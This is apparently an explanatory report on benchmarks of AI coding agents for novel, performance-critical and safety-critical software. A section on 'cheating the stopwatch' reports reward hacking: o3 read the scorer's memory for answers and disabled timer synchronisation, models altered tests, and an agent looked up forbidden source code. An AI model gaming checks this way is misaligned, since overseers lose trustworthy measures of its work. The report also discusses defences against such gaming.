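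None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%, while the other six models never did. These scores are from May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

A full rebuild is a strict standard because the program must pass every test, and the typical program has 770. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99.5% chance of passing each test, it would pass them all only about 2% of the time. At 99.9% per test, it would do so 46% of the time. Real failures cluster, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a nearly complete program can earn no credit. The 3% figure is more informative, because a program that fails more than one test in 20 probably has real gaps.

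Unfamiliarity does not explain which programs were hard. FFmpeg and the interpreter for PHP, a language used by a large share of websites, are among the best-known programs in the world, and their source code has been public for many years. No model succeeded on either. Agents did better on small tools such as `gron`, which makes a common data format easier to search. Size clearly mattered more than fame. If having seen the original were the main advantage, at least some famous programs should have been easier than obscure ones of a similar size, but the programs vary so much in size that this is hard to check from the published scores.

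Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents were recalling memorized code by making them write in a different language from the original. Agents that relied on memory should have done worse. The two Claude Opus models did, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. More of the agents switched to Python, which may have suited them better than their first choice. The effect was much clearer when the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the source code.

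The agents also stopped early. They were allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model requests, at a cost of $3.81, and GPT-5.4 averaged 16. An agent in ProgramBench must choose which inputs to try on the original program, and it gets no test results to show what it has missed. In *SWE-AGI*, a failed submission showed the agent that its work was unfinished, and GPT-5.3-Codex took about 300 recorded actions on each hard task. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, but an agent has little reason to continue without evidence that its program is incomplete.

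### A C compiler written by parallel agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project at Anthropic, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the language most operating systems are written in. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run.

Each agent worked in its own container and claimed a job by adding a file to a shared folder, so that no two agents did the same one. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the common code, and the harness started it on another job. The agents had no internet access. In nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. The sessions cost just under $20,000, roughly 5,000 times the average cost of a ProgramBench task with Claude Opus 4.7.

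The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, along with large programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It also fell short of a full replacement for existing compilers in several ways:

- It could not produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on an ordinary PC, so it handed that stage to GCC, the standard open-source compiler.
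- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and the demonstration used GCC's.
- The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off.
- Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

A 99% pass rate would also count as a failure under ProgramBench's main rule, although it would easily clear the 95% threshold.

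Very little about the compiler was new, and the agents had an exceptionally complete specification. C has a published standard, and decades of work on other compilers have produced large test suites. Thousands of existing C programs also serve as tests, because a correct compiler should compile them into programs that work.

GCC also served as a reference when the tests were not enough. Linux is a single large program, so when the agents tried to compile it, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini changed the harness to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Without GCC, someone would have had to find another way to divide the problem.

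The project is therefore strong evidence that agents can build a large system of a known kind from scratch, given enough attempts and a reliable way to find mistakes, but it is weak evidence about systems for which no reference exists. Building the compiler also took human work to arrange the tests and the harness.

### Karpathy's nanochat

The best-known argument that agents fail at new code comes from Andrej Karpathy's work on nanochat, a project of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a simple version of ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that coding agents were "net unhelpful" for it, although they were good at boilerplate.

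Karpathy explained why in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When several graphics processors train a model together, they must combine their results after each step. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written a shorter routine. He said the models kept trying to bring back the standard component and also added checks for errors that did not matter in such a small project.

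Karpathy concluded, in the excerpt published as *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". Patel objected that the techniques Karpathy was adding to nanochat had already appeared in research papers, and perhaps in public code.

Patel's objection is a good one. Nanochat was not a new kind of system, and its routine for combining results did a well-known job, though Karpathy wrote it in an unusual way. The models had plenty of relevant examples to learn from, but most were conventional training programs, so the models treated his deliberate departure from convention as a mistake.

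This also helps explain why agents could write a compiler more than ten times the size of nanochat less than four months later. The compiler's agents could use any conventional design as long as C programs compiled correctly. Nanochat had to be short, clear and written in Karpathy's style, so passing a test would not have been enough. Better models also explain part of the difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 did not exist at the time of the interview.

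Karpathy's assessment changed quickly. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy dates the turning point for coding agents to December 2025, two months after the interview. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that Karpathy had stopped writing code by hand by March 2026.

That month Karpathy also used an agent to improve nanochat itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent worked for two days, ran about 700 experiments on a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. The changes also worked on a larger model. According to Latent Space, they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

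An agent had now made useful changes to the same project on which agents had been unhelpful five months earlier, but the job was different. Each experiment produced a number that showed whether the change had helped, so the agent could keep what worked and discard the rest. Writing nanochat had required judgments about style and simplicity that could not be reduced to such a number. Latent Space also notes that the agent was not doing "novel research". Nobody has published a repeat of the original job with a newer model, so Karpathy's change of mind remains one expert's experience.

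### An algorithm nobody had found

A result from October 2026 on two old problems in computer science is much harder to explain as the reuse of an existing solution.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, 1, 2, 5. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes 100 times as many steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as every pair of towns on a road map. Its standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had found slightly faster methods for both problems, but none that lowered the exponent in n² or n³. Many assumed this was impossible, and used that assumption to show that many other problems had no fast solution either.

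An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. The computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

If each step took the same time in both methods, the new one would save only about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers. To halve the time, the list would need about 10^376 numbers. The speedup has little practical use, but the result matters because it disproves an assumption that many other results depend on.

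The result is still strictly new. The answer could not have been in the model's training data, because nobody had found one, and many experts had doubted that one existed. The model may have combined known techniques, as human mathematicians usually do, but if novelty alone were enough to put a task out of reach, the model should have failed at this one.

The problem is also easier to specify than most new software, because its goal fits in a sentence and nobody has to ask users what they want. A proof establishes that the method works for every possible list, including ones that nobody would think to test. Experts can take a long time to check such a proof, so feedback can be slow, but they have a clear standard to apply.

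The result does not show how often models succeed at this kind of work, because researchers publish the open problems that a model solves but seldom the ones it fails to solve. Measuring a success rate would require choosing the problems in advance and counting the attempts on each.

### Is novelty itself the obstacle?

New software often lacks other things that an agent needs. There may be no older program to compare it with and no tests, and the people who want it may not yet agree on what it should do. The evidence suggests that these gaps usually matter more than novelty itself. Agents wrote MoonBit programs despite having few examples of the language, because they could follow written standards and keep testing. A model found a new algorithm for a precisely defined problem. Agents did badly at rebuilding some of the world's most familiar programs when the programs were large and the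 agents had to discover the requirements themselves.

Models still do better with familiar code and languages. Three of the four models in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison did clearly worse on private code, and some weaker models failed even the easy MoonBit tasks. But at least for the leading models, those gaps are much smaller than a year's improvement.

The strongest remaining argument that novelty makes software hard to automate applies to software whose purpose is still being worked out. Nobody could have written a full set of tests for the first spreadsheet until someone decided that changing one number should update the others. Benchmarks are poorly suited to this kind of work because whoever writes the verifier has to know the right behavior in advance. Scores on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence of whether an agent could invent such a product.

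Nanochat suggests that getting a model to respect an unusual design choice is a second difficulty, and an easier one to measure. Researchers could write two versions of the same program, one conventional and one unusual but equally sound, and ask agents to add the same features to both, with the same tests and instructions. If agents did worse on the unusual version, the difference would show how much their habits hurt their performance.

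## Performance-critical code

Performance-critical code has to give correct results and run fast enough, or in little enough memory, on particular hardware. Examples include video converters, database engines, and kernels, the small programs that do a language model's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). Such code is rare but easy to time. If quick feedback matters more to agents than familiarity with similar code, this should be one of the first hard kinds of work they master.

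### From a slow program to a faster one

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to prepare a folder of photographs for a website. An engineer who wants to speed it up would usually go through six steps:

1. **Profile the program.** A profiler is a tool that records how long each function runs.
2. **Find the bottleneck.** Resizing takes 30 seconds and no other function takes more than 15, so resizing is the place to start.
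3. **Form a hypothesis.** The function handles one number at a time, although the processor can do the same arithmetic on eight numbers at once.
4. **Rewrite the function** so that it works in groups of eight.
5. **Check correctness.** The new images should match the old ones, even when a picture's width is not a multiple of eight.
6. **Measure again**, on the same machine with the same photographs.

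If resizing becomes 10 times faster, it takes 3 seconds and the whole program takes 73. The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so here it is 100/73, or 1.37. The general rule is known as Amdahl's law:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the running time that the function took and s is the speedup of that function. Even if resizing took no time at all, the program would run only 1.43 times faster. A 10-fold speedup of a function that takes 3% of the time yields just 1.03. An agent that picks the wrong function can write excellent code and achieve almost nothing.

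In 2025, agents had trouble finding the function that was slowing a program down. *GSO* by Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025), two benchmarks built from real speed improvements to open-source projects, both list this among the agents' main weaknesses. Sometimes the slowness doesn't come from a single function. Gu and colleagues describe how Twitter cut its response times to a third by moving key components from Ruby to Java and Scala, which meant redesigning them. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, specialized compilers such as TurboFan improved performance by only 5–10%. Reaching the engine's 20-fold total speedup through 10% improvements alone would take 32 of them.

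Shetty, Jain and colleagues found that agents often tried "lazy" optimizations, such as changing compiler settings, and struggled with low-level languages like C. Many popular Python libraries run their heaviest computations in C, so an agent that edits only the Python may never change the slow code.

Speed gains are also hard to measure, because heat and other programs affect running times. If running times for the same code have a standard deviation of 5%, it takes about 50 runs of each version to tell a real 2% gain from chance with reasonable confidence. An agent that times each version once may keep a useless change or discard a good one. The more changes it tries, the more useless ones it is likely to keep, since even with 50 runs of each version, two or three of every 100 useless changes will look like improvements.

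The best code for one chip may be slow on another, and little public code exists for newly released chips. When Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models details of the target GPU in *KernelBench*, the models rarely used them to tailor their code.

### Scoring a faster program

A benchmark has to combine correctness and speed in one score. KernelBench uses fast_p, the share of tasks on which the model's code is both correct and more than p times as fast as the original. With p = 0, the score is the share of correct answers. With p = 1, the code must be faster than the original, and with p = 2, more than twice as fast.

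GSO compares the agent with the expert who made the original improvement. To pass, the agent's code must be correct and reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Suppose that on each of four tasks an expert made the program four times faster, so that the agent needs a speedup of 3.8:

| Agent's result | Counts for fast_1 | Counts for fast_2 | Passes GSO's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times faster, correct | Yes | No | No |
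| 3 times faster, correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.9 times faster, correct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 times faster, wrong answers | No | No | No |
| **Score** | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

The same four programs score from 25% to 75%, depending on the cutoff. Agents can speed up programs and still score low on GSO, or score high on fast_1 without matching an expert. *SWE-fficiency* avoids a cutoff by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's, so the program that runs three times faster would score 0.75 if the expert made it four times faster.

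The wrong average can also hide a slowdown. Suppose two tests each take one second, and a change makes one 1,000 times faster and the other 10 times slower. Together they now take just over 10 seconds instead of two, yet the geometric mean of the speedups is 10. GSO uses the harmonic mean, which is 0.2 here, matching the fivefold increase in total time.

### Single kernels and whole projects

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations such as multiplying two matrices, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, a model receives working code in PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and has to write a faster version. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 10% of the tasks in the first level, 24% in the second and 12% in the third.

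Those were single attempts without feedback. When Ouyang, Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1 the errors and running times from its code and had it revise the code over several rounds, its score on the second level rose from 36% to 72%. The model was the same in both tests, so feedback alone accounted for the gain.

Specialized training has since nearly saturated the benchmark. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels. Its kernels ran faster than the output of PyTorch's optimizing compiler, a harder baseline than plain PyTorch, on almost all of the first two levels and on about nine in ten of the complete networks.

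Agents' scores on whole projects started lower. GSO has 102 tasks from 10 projects, and no agent passed more than 5% of them at its launch in May 2025. By the end of the year, the leading models passed just over a quarter. In November 2025, *SWE-fficiency* set agents 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including the numerical library NumPy. On average, the agents achieved less than 0.15 times the expert's speedup. All these scores predate the release of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so they are weak evidence of the limits of current agents.

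The results suggest that the difficulty was in finding the slow code. KernelBench specifies exactly which code to replace, while in the other two benchmarks an agent has to find the slow code among thousands of functions. The comparison is rough because KernelBench also requires only that the model beat a general-purpose library, which is often easier than matching a specialist who has already studied the same problem, as the other two require.

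### FrontierSWE

FrontierSWE, made by the company Proximal, gives agents up to 20 hours for each task. Its first version, released in the first half of 2026, included tasks such as optimizing compilers and training models to predict protein properties. According to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of the tasks.

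Prime Intellect, an AI company, helped design one of the tasks and examined the results closely. The agent had to speed up a layer of Granite, an IBM language model. Human engineers had already optimized it with specialized kernels, so no obvious improvements remained. The scoring program compared each submission with a hidden, optimized version.

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which involves a lot of arithmetic that the GPU can do in parallel. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, repeating a small step for each token. The strongest runs handled the two stages separately and replaced the slow reference code in each with fused kernels. These combine several operations so that the GPU doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

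Only two runs came close to the hidden version's speed, one by Codex and one by Google's Gemini. The others mostly identified how the layer worked and the need for specialized kernels. Many sped up decoding but not prefill, or failed the correctness check.

That check was strict because a computer rounds most results, and the order of the operations affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A faster kernel usually changes the order, so its results differ slightly from the original's. The task required a close match in the final output and in the layer's internal state, on inputs the agent had not seen. Changes that sped up the kernel could make it incorrect, so an agent had to work on speed and correctness together.

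The agents could also have written CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, or PTX, a still lower-level language that gives finer control, but none of the final submissions contained either. Most agents stopped at Triton, a more convenient language, although Prime Intellect thinks there was room for optimizations specific to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips in the test. This fits the "lazy" habits that GSO described a year earlier. Hardly any agents tried to write CUDA or PTX, so the test does not establish that they were unable to.

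A second speed task used libswscale, the part of FFmpeg that resizes video frames and converts their colors. Programmers have tuned FFmpeg by hand for many years. For some time, no model passed the task's correctness checks. According to a late May 2026 post by Proximal, quoted in Trendshift's *Proximal-Labs/frontier-swe* (2026), the first model to pass rewrote the library in Zig, a fairly young programming language. The rewrite was still slightly slower than the code Proximal compared it with.

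Agents soon began to do well on the first version. Backlist's *Claude Fable 5 ranks #1 on FrontierSWE* reproduces an announcement by Proximal that the Anthropic model had made the largest jump since the benchmark's release. On many tasks it worked productively for close to 20 hours, and it reached the top of the scale on some of them. Stopping early was a weakness of agents in ProgramBench, and persistence is especially valuable in performance work because an agent can always run another experiment.

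Proximal released a second version of FrontierSWE in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, it has 34 tasks in five fields: implementation, performance engineering, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. One task is to rewrite Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in Zig, and another is to train a weather forecasting model. Each model attempts every task five times in the same simple harness, for a total of up to 3,400 hours of work per model.

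By October 2026, the leading scores were about 65%. These are averages of partial scores, so 65% does not mean that agents completed 65% of the tasks. The average also combines speeding up programs with building them and doing research, so a model could reach 65% while doing much worse on one kind of work than on another. The leaderboard therefore gives separate scores for implementation and performance, and the performance score is the relevant one here. The tasks also changed between versions, so the rise from near-total failure to 65% may not be due only to better agents.

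### Speed as a target for search

Because running times rank every attempt, a program can generate thousands of variants, keep the fastest and build on them.

To use AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. Gemini models then propose changes. The system runs each new program, stores the good ones with their scores, and includes some of them in later prompts so the models can improve on earlier successes. Bad proposals do little harm because the evaluator rejects them.

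Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results in production. One is a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%, a large saving at Google's scale. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time. DeepMind says that the system reduced kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

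These gains are better evidence than a benchmark score, because Google depends on the code. But people had already done the first two of the six steps, identifying a kernel worth improving and working out how to measure it. AlphaEvolve then searched for the rewrite. Karpathy's agent had a similar advantage when it made nanochat train faster, since it started with a single number to reduce.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) reports the same strength in models that took Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers. Since early 2024, the company had asked applicants to speed up a program on a simulated processor, and more than 1,000 people took the test. Claude Opus 4 beat most of them in the same amount of time, so Hume, an engineer at Anthropic, made the test harder. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants' results within the two-hour limit.

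The simulator counts clock cycles exactly, so the score has no noise. In the version Anthropic later published, the starting program takes 147,734 cycles. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced this to 1,790 in a casual session. After 11.5 hours in a harness built for long searches, it reached 1,487, a 99-fold speedup over the starting program. Hume reported in January 2026 that the best people could still beat the model if they had unlimited time.

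To find a test that the model could not pass, Hume replaced realistic work with puzzles for an imaginary processor that has a tiny, odd instruction set. Applicants must solve them using as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 did badly. Having an exact score to improve was evidently not enough for it to do well on a machine unlike anything in its training data, which supports the premise that models do better on familiar work. However, the new test provides no debugging tools, so applicants have to build their own, and poorer feedback may explain some of the difference.

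Search is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model equals or exceeds its predecessor on coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. An engineer could let it try roughly twice as many ideas for the same money.

### Cheating the stopwatch

The more thoroughly a system searches for a better score, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the scoring. In February 2025, for example, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Within a day, outside programmers reran some of the kernels and found that one with a reported speedup of about 150 times was actually three times slower than the original.

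The error came partly from how the evaluation program used memory. It ran the original code first, which left the correct answer in the GPU's memory. It then ran the new kernel, which could receive the same memory for its own answer. A kernel that did no work could therefore appear to return the correct answer almost instantly. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to "cheat", apologized, and began correcting its evaluation and claims.

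The search kept kernels that happened to exploit the memory because they got very high scores, though nobody had told the system to do this. A human reviewer might have been suspicious of a 150-fold gain over code that specialists had already tuned.

Later models interfered with the measurement more directly. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. The model's program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. GSO's maintainers found that some models attempted such tricks on up to 30% of its tasks, and began adjusting scores to exclude those attempts.

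The same thing happened when Anthropic released its hiring test as a public challenge. On the first day, the company received several solutions that ran in under 1,300 cycles, well below the cycle count of Claude's best solution. None was valid, because in every case a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier.

It can be hard to say what counts as cheating. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, takes the largest number in each row, and then subtracts the average of that one number from the number itself, so the answer is always zero. A program that skips the multiplication and returns zeros is a valid optimization because it is correct for every input. But a high score on this task doesn't show whether a model can write a fast matrix multiplication.

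One defense is to score agents on hidden inputs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem in long coding tasks by giving agents visible tests that check each feature separately and holding back tests that combine the features as a real user would. The same idea works for speed, because an agent that has prepared a fast path for the published inputs gains nothing from it if the scorer uses different ones, as the scorer did in the Granite task.

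FrontierSWE has also switched from clock time to instruction counts, which record how many instructions the processor carries out. The count hardly varies between runs, so a lucky run cannot be mistaken for an improvement. It is also harder to cheat, because tampering with the clock does not affect it. But it is a less direct measure of speed, which is what users care about, because instructions take different amounts of time. Fetching a number from main memory can take about a hundred times longer than fetching it from the small, fast memory beside the processor, yet each counts as one instruction. A program can therefore execute fewer instructions and run more slowly.

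### Programs with many users

Even an accurate timing from a test machine may be a poor guide to how a program performs in use. Suppose a GPU can answer one request in 50 milliseconds, or a batch of 16 in 200 milliseconds. Batching raises its output from 20 requests per second to 80, but makes each user wait at least four times as long, plus the time it takes to collect a batch. An agent will choose batching if told to maximize requests per second and reject it if told to minimize waiting, but neither measurement is enough to determine which choice suits the business.

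Memory, electricity and maintenance also matter. Gu and colleagues argue that full autonomy may be undesirable in optimization, because the right tradeoff depends on outside factors such as the hardware, and because the fastest code is often hard to read. A kernel that saves 2% may not be worth using if only one engineer understands it.

A live service must also handle traffic surges, machine failures and requests of very different lengths, often while engineers are updating it. These conditions are hard to reproduce in a test. They may partly explain why, in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models, even though similar systems had succeeded on isolated kernels.

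Engineers can build many of these limits into the score. For example, they might ask for the most requests per second, provided that 99% of users get an answer within 300 milliseconds and the program fits in a given amount of memory. An agent can search within such limits as easily as it can minimize a single number. But someone has to know the limits, and a team often discovers one only when an optimized service violates it.

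## Safety-critical code

Safety-critical code controls airliners, car brakes and infusion pumps, so its failures can kill. The work differs from other programming because developers must produce evidence of safety before anyone may use the code, even if it is only a ten-line function that checks an engine's speed. Engineers can measure how fast a program runs in seconds, but they have no quick way to show that it will fail less than once in a billion hours.

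### What the standards require

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and ISO 26262 is the one for cars. Both require more evidence when a failure would do more harm. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety. ISO 26262 has four, and D is the strictest.

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, give an example of a level D function from AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The engine's speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, so the function reports an error if `rpm < 800 || rpm > 6000`. Under standards like these, the team needs several kinds of evidence for that one line:

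- **Traceability.** The requirement has a number, REQ_ENG_001, which a comment in the code cites. Reviewers can then find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for.
- **Structural coverage.** The tests must exercise the code thoroughly. At level A of DO-178C, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Speeds of 500, 3,000 and 7,000 do that here.
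- **Independent review.** Someone other than the author has to check the work.
- **A coding standard.** The team must define one and follow it. For C and C++ this is often MISRA, a set of rules that restrict risky features of the languages.

A function can be wrong even when its tests achieve full coverage. The same three tests would pass if the programmer had typed `rpm <= 800`, which wrongly rejects a speed of exactly 800. DO-178C therefore also requires tests based on the requirements, including values at the limits.

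A coding agent could write this function in seconds, but the team would still have to assemble the evidence. Wei and Zhu (2026) therefore argue in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that accepting generated code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment.

### Why passing tests is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli say that life-critical systems on missions of one to ten hours usually have a target failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, which is too low to establish by testing.

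Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r times per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a run so long that a program with rate r would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For 99% confidence, the run must last about 4.6/r hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples.

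| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one copy running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

With 10,000 copies running day and night, the last row would still take 34 years. A single failure would invalidate the result, and fixing the bug would create a new program that has to be tested from the start.

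Butler and Finelli examined several ways around the problem. One is to track how quickly a program improves as testers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Another is to run the tests faster than real time. This helps with a system that handles one input a day, but less with flight controls, which handle ten or more per second.

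A third approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions failed independently, each on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on only one flight in ten billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at such low failure rates without the testing the method was meant to avoid.

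A long record of trouble-free use is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that calculating reliability from such a record is valid only if testers detect every failure and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

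These limits apply to human code too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its targets. *Design for Validation* quotes an official at Britain's aviation authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the authority could not establish some things about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". In place of such proof, the standards rely largely on evidence about how people developed the software. IEC 61508, for example, assigns a reliability target to a safety function but, according to Ladkin and Littlewood, does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. It recommends development methods instead. People have decades of experience with how well those methods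 work when human engineers follow them, but very little with how well they work when an agent writes the code.

### The argument about nines

Benchmark scores, including time horizons at 50% or 80% success, are far from these targets. They are not directly comparable, because the scores measure failures per task and the targets limit failures per hour of use, and reviewers can catch a failed task before anyone runs the code. But the 3/r rule applies to tasks as well as hours. An agent that solved all 500 tasks on a benchmark could still fail on up to 3/500 of similar tasks, or about one in 170.

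Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that people underestimate how far coding agents still are from reliable autonomy. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means eliminating nine in ten failures, which is a larger step than it sounds. Gorman, who trains software developers, says this step is just as hard as reaching 90% was, and that 99.9% is "just as hard again".

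The chance of an undetected error grows with the length of the task. If a model gets 99% of its steps right and its checks catch 90% of the errors, an average of one step in a thousand goes wrong undetected, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an undetected error is 37%. Gorman expects the most economical arrangement to keep a person involved.

Gorman's argument makes two different claims about effort, and the forecast depends heavily on which is right. The first is that each additional nine takes the same effort. Nine nines would then take nine times as much effort as the first, which is a lot but not prohibitive. The second is that effort "rises exponentially" beyond a certain point. If it doubled with each nine, nine nines would take 511 times as much effort as the first. Gorman supports the second claim with a general graph of engineering effort against defects removed, not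 with data on agents.

The best objection is that the effort required depends on how errors are found. Testing finds them one at a time, and rarer errors take longer to find, whereas a mathematical proof covers every input at once. If a reliable program checks the proof, the agent does not have to be reliable, because it can fail nine times out of ten and try again. Gorman anticipates this objection, replying that checks this effective "don't come cheap". Recent work on proofs tests that claim.

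### How formal verification works

Formal verification involves a specification written in logic, the code, and a computer-checked proof that the code meets the specification.

The specification for a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list has two parts: the result must be in the list, and nothing in the list may be larger. The code stores the first number, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that the stored number is the largest so far. This is true after the first number, and each step keeps it true because the code keeps the larger of the two numbers. At the end, the code has checked every number, so the stored number is the largest in the list. The proof holds for lists of any length, including ones that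 no tester would think to try.

Proof tools differ in how much of the proof they automate. In Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust), the programmer supplies hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver fills in the rest. In Lean, someone has to write out the proof in more detail, but a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) explains that this is attractive for AI because the correctness of a model's proof, however strange, depends only on that small, well-examined checker.

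A proof checker also gives an agent immediate feedback on rare failures, because even a bug that would appear once in a billion hours blocks the proof.

### Proofs written by AI in 2025 and 2026

Progress has been fast. VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, appeared in 2025. The best model at the time proved 4.9% of its programs correct in one attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a harness in which copies of Anthropic's Fable 5 divide a proof into smaller ones and work on them in parallel. EasyProver settled all 189 tasks without extra training of the model. The table compares its scores with two earlier sets of results.

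| Benchmark | General models, 128 attempts (March 2026) | *Goedel-Code-Prover* (March 2026) | EasyProver (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 11–20% | 69% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 11–24% | 54% | 79% |
| AlgoVeri | 5–18% | 62% | 100% |

EasyProver's scores include tasks where the system proved the program either correct or incorrect, while the other columns include only proofs of correctness. Its CLEVER score covers only the 143 of 161 tasks that worked with a newer version of Lean.

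The vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, is much larger, with more than 12,000 problems in three languages. It provides the specification, and the model must write the code and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that, in the first results, at least one of the tested models solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a score of 68% at release for DafnyBench, an older test that asks only for the missing hints. *AxDafny* (2026) raised that score to 92.7%.

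A newer benchmark, VeriContest, has about a thousand competition problems in Rust. When it came out in May 2026, the best model could prove only 13.95% of its programs correct on the first attempt. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 problems. The work took 35 hours, and the median proof cost $1.20.

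Feedback mattered at least as much as the newer model. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts, although it may have seen some of the published proofs in training.

These costs are strong evidence against Gorman's claim for short programs with a finished specification. The hardest group of problems cost only three times as much per proof as the easiest. Each proof cost a dollar or two and held for every input, so there was no need to pay increasing amounts for each additional nine of reliability.

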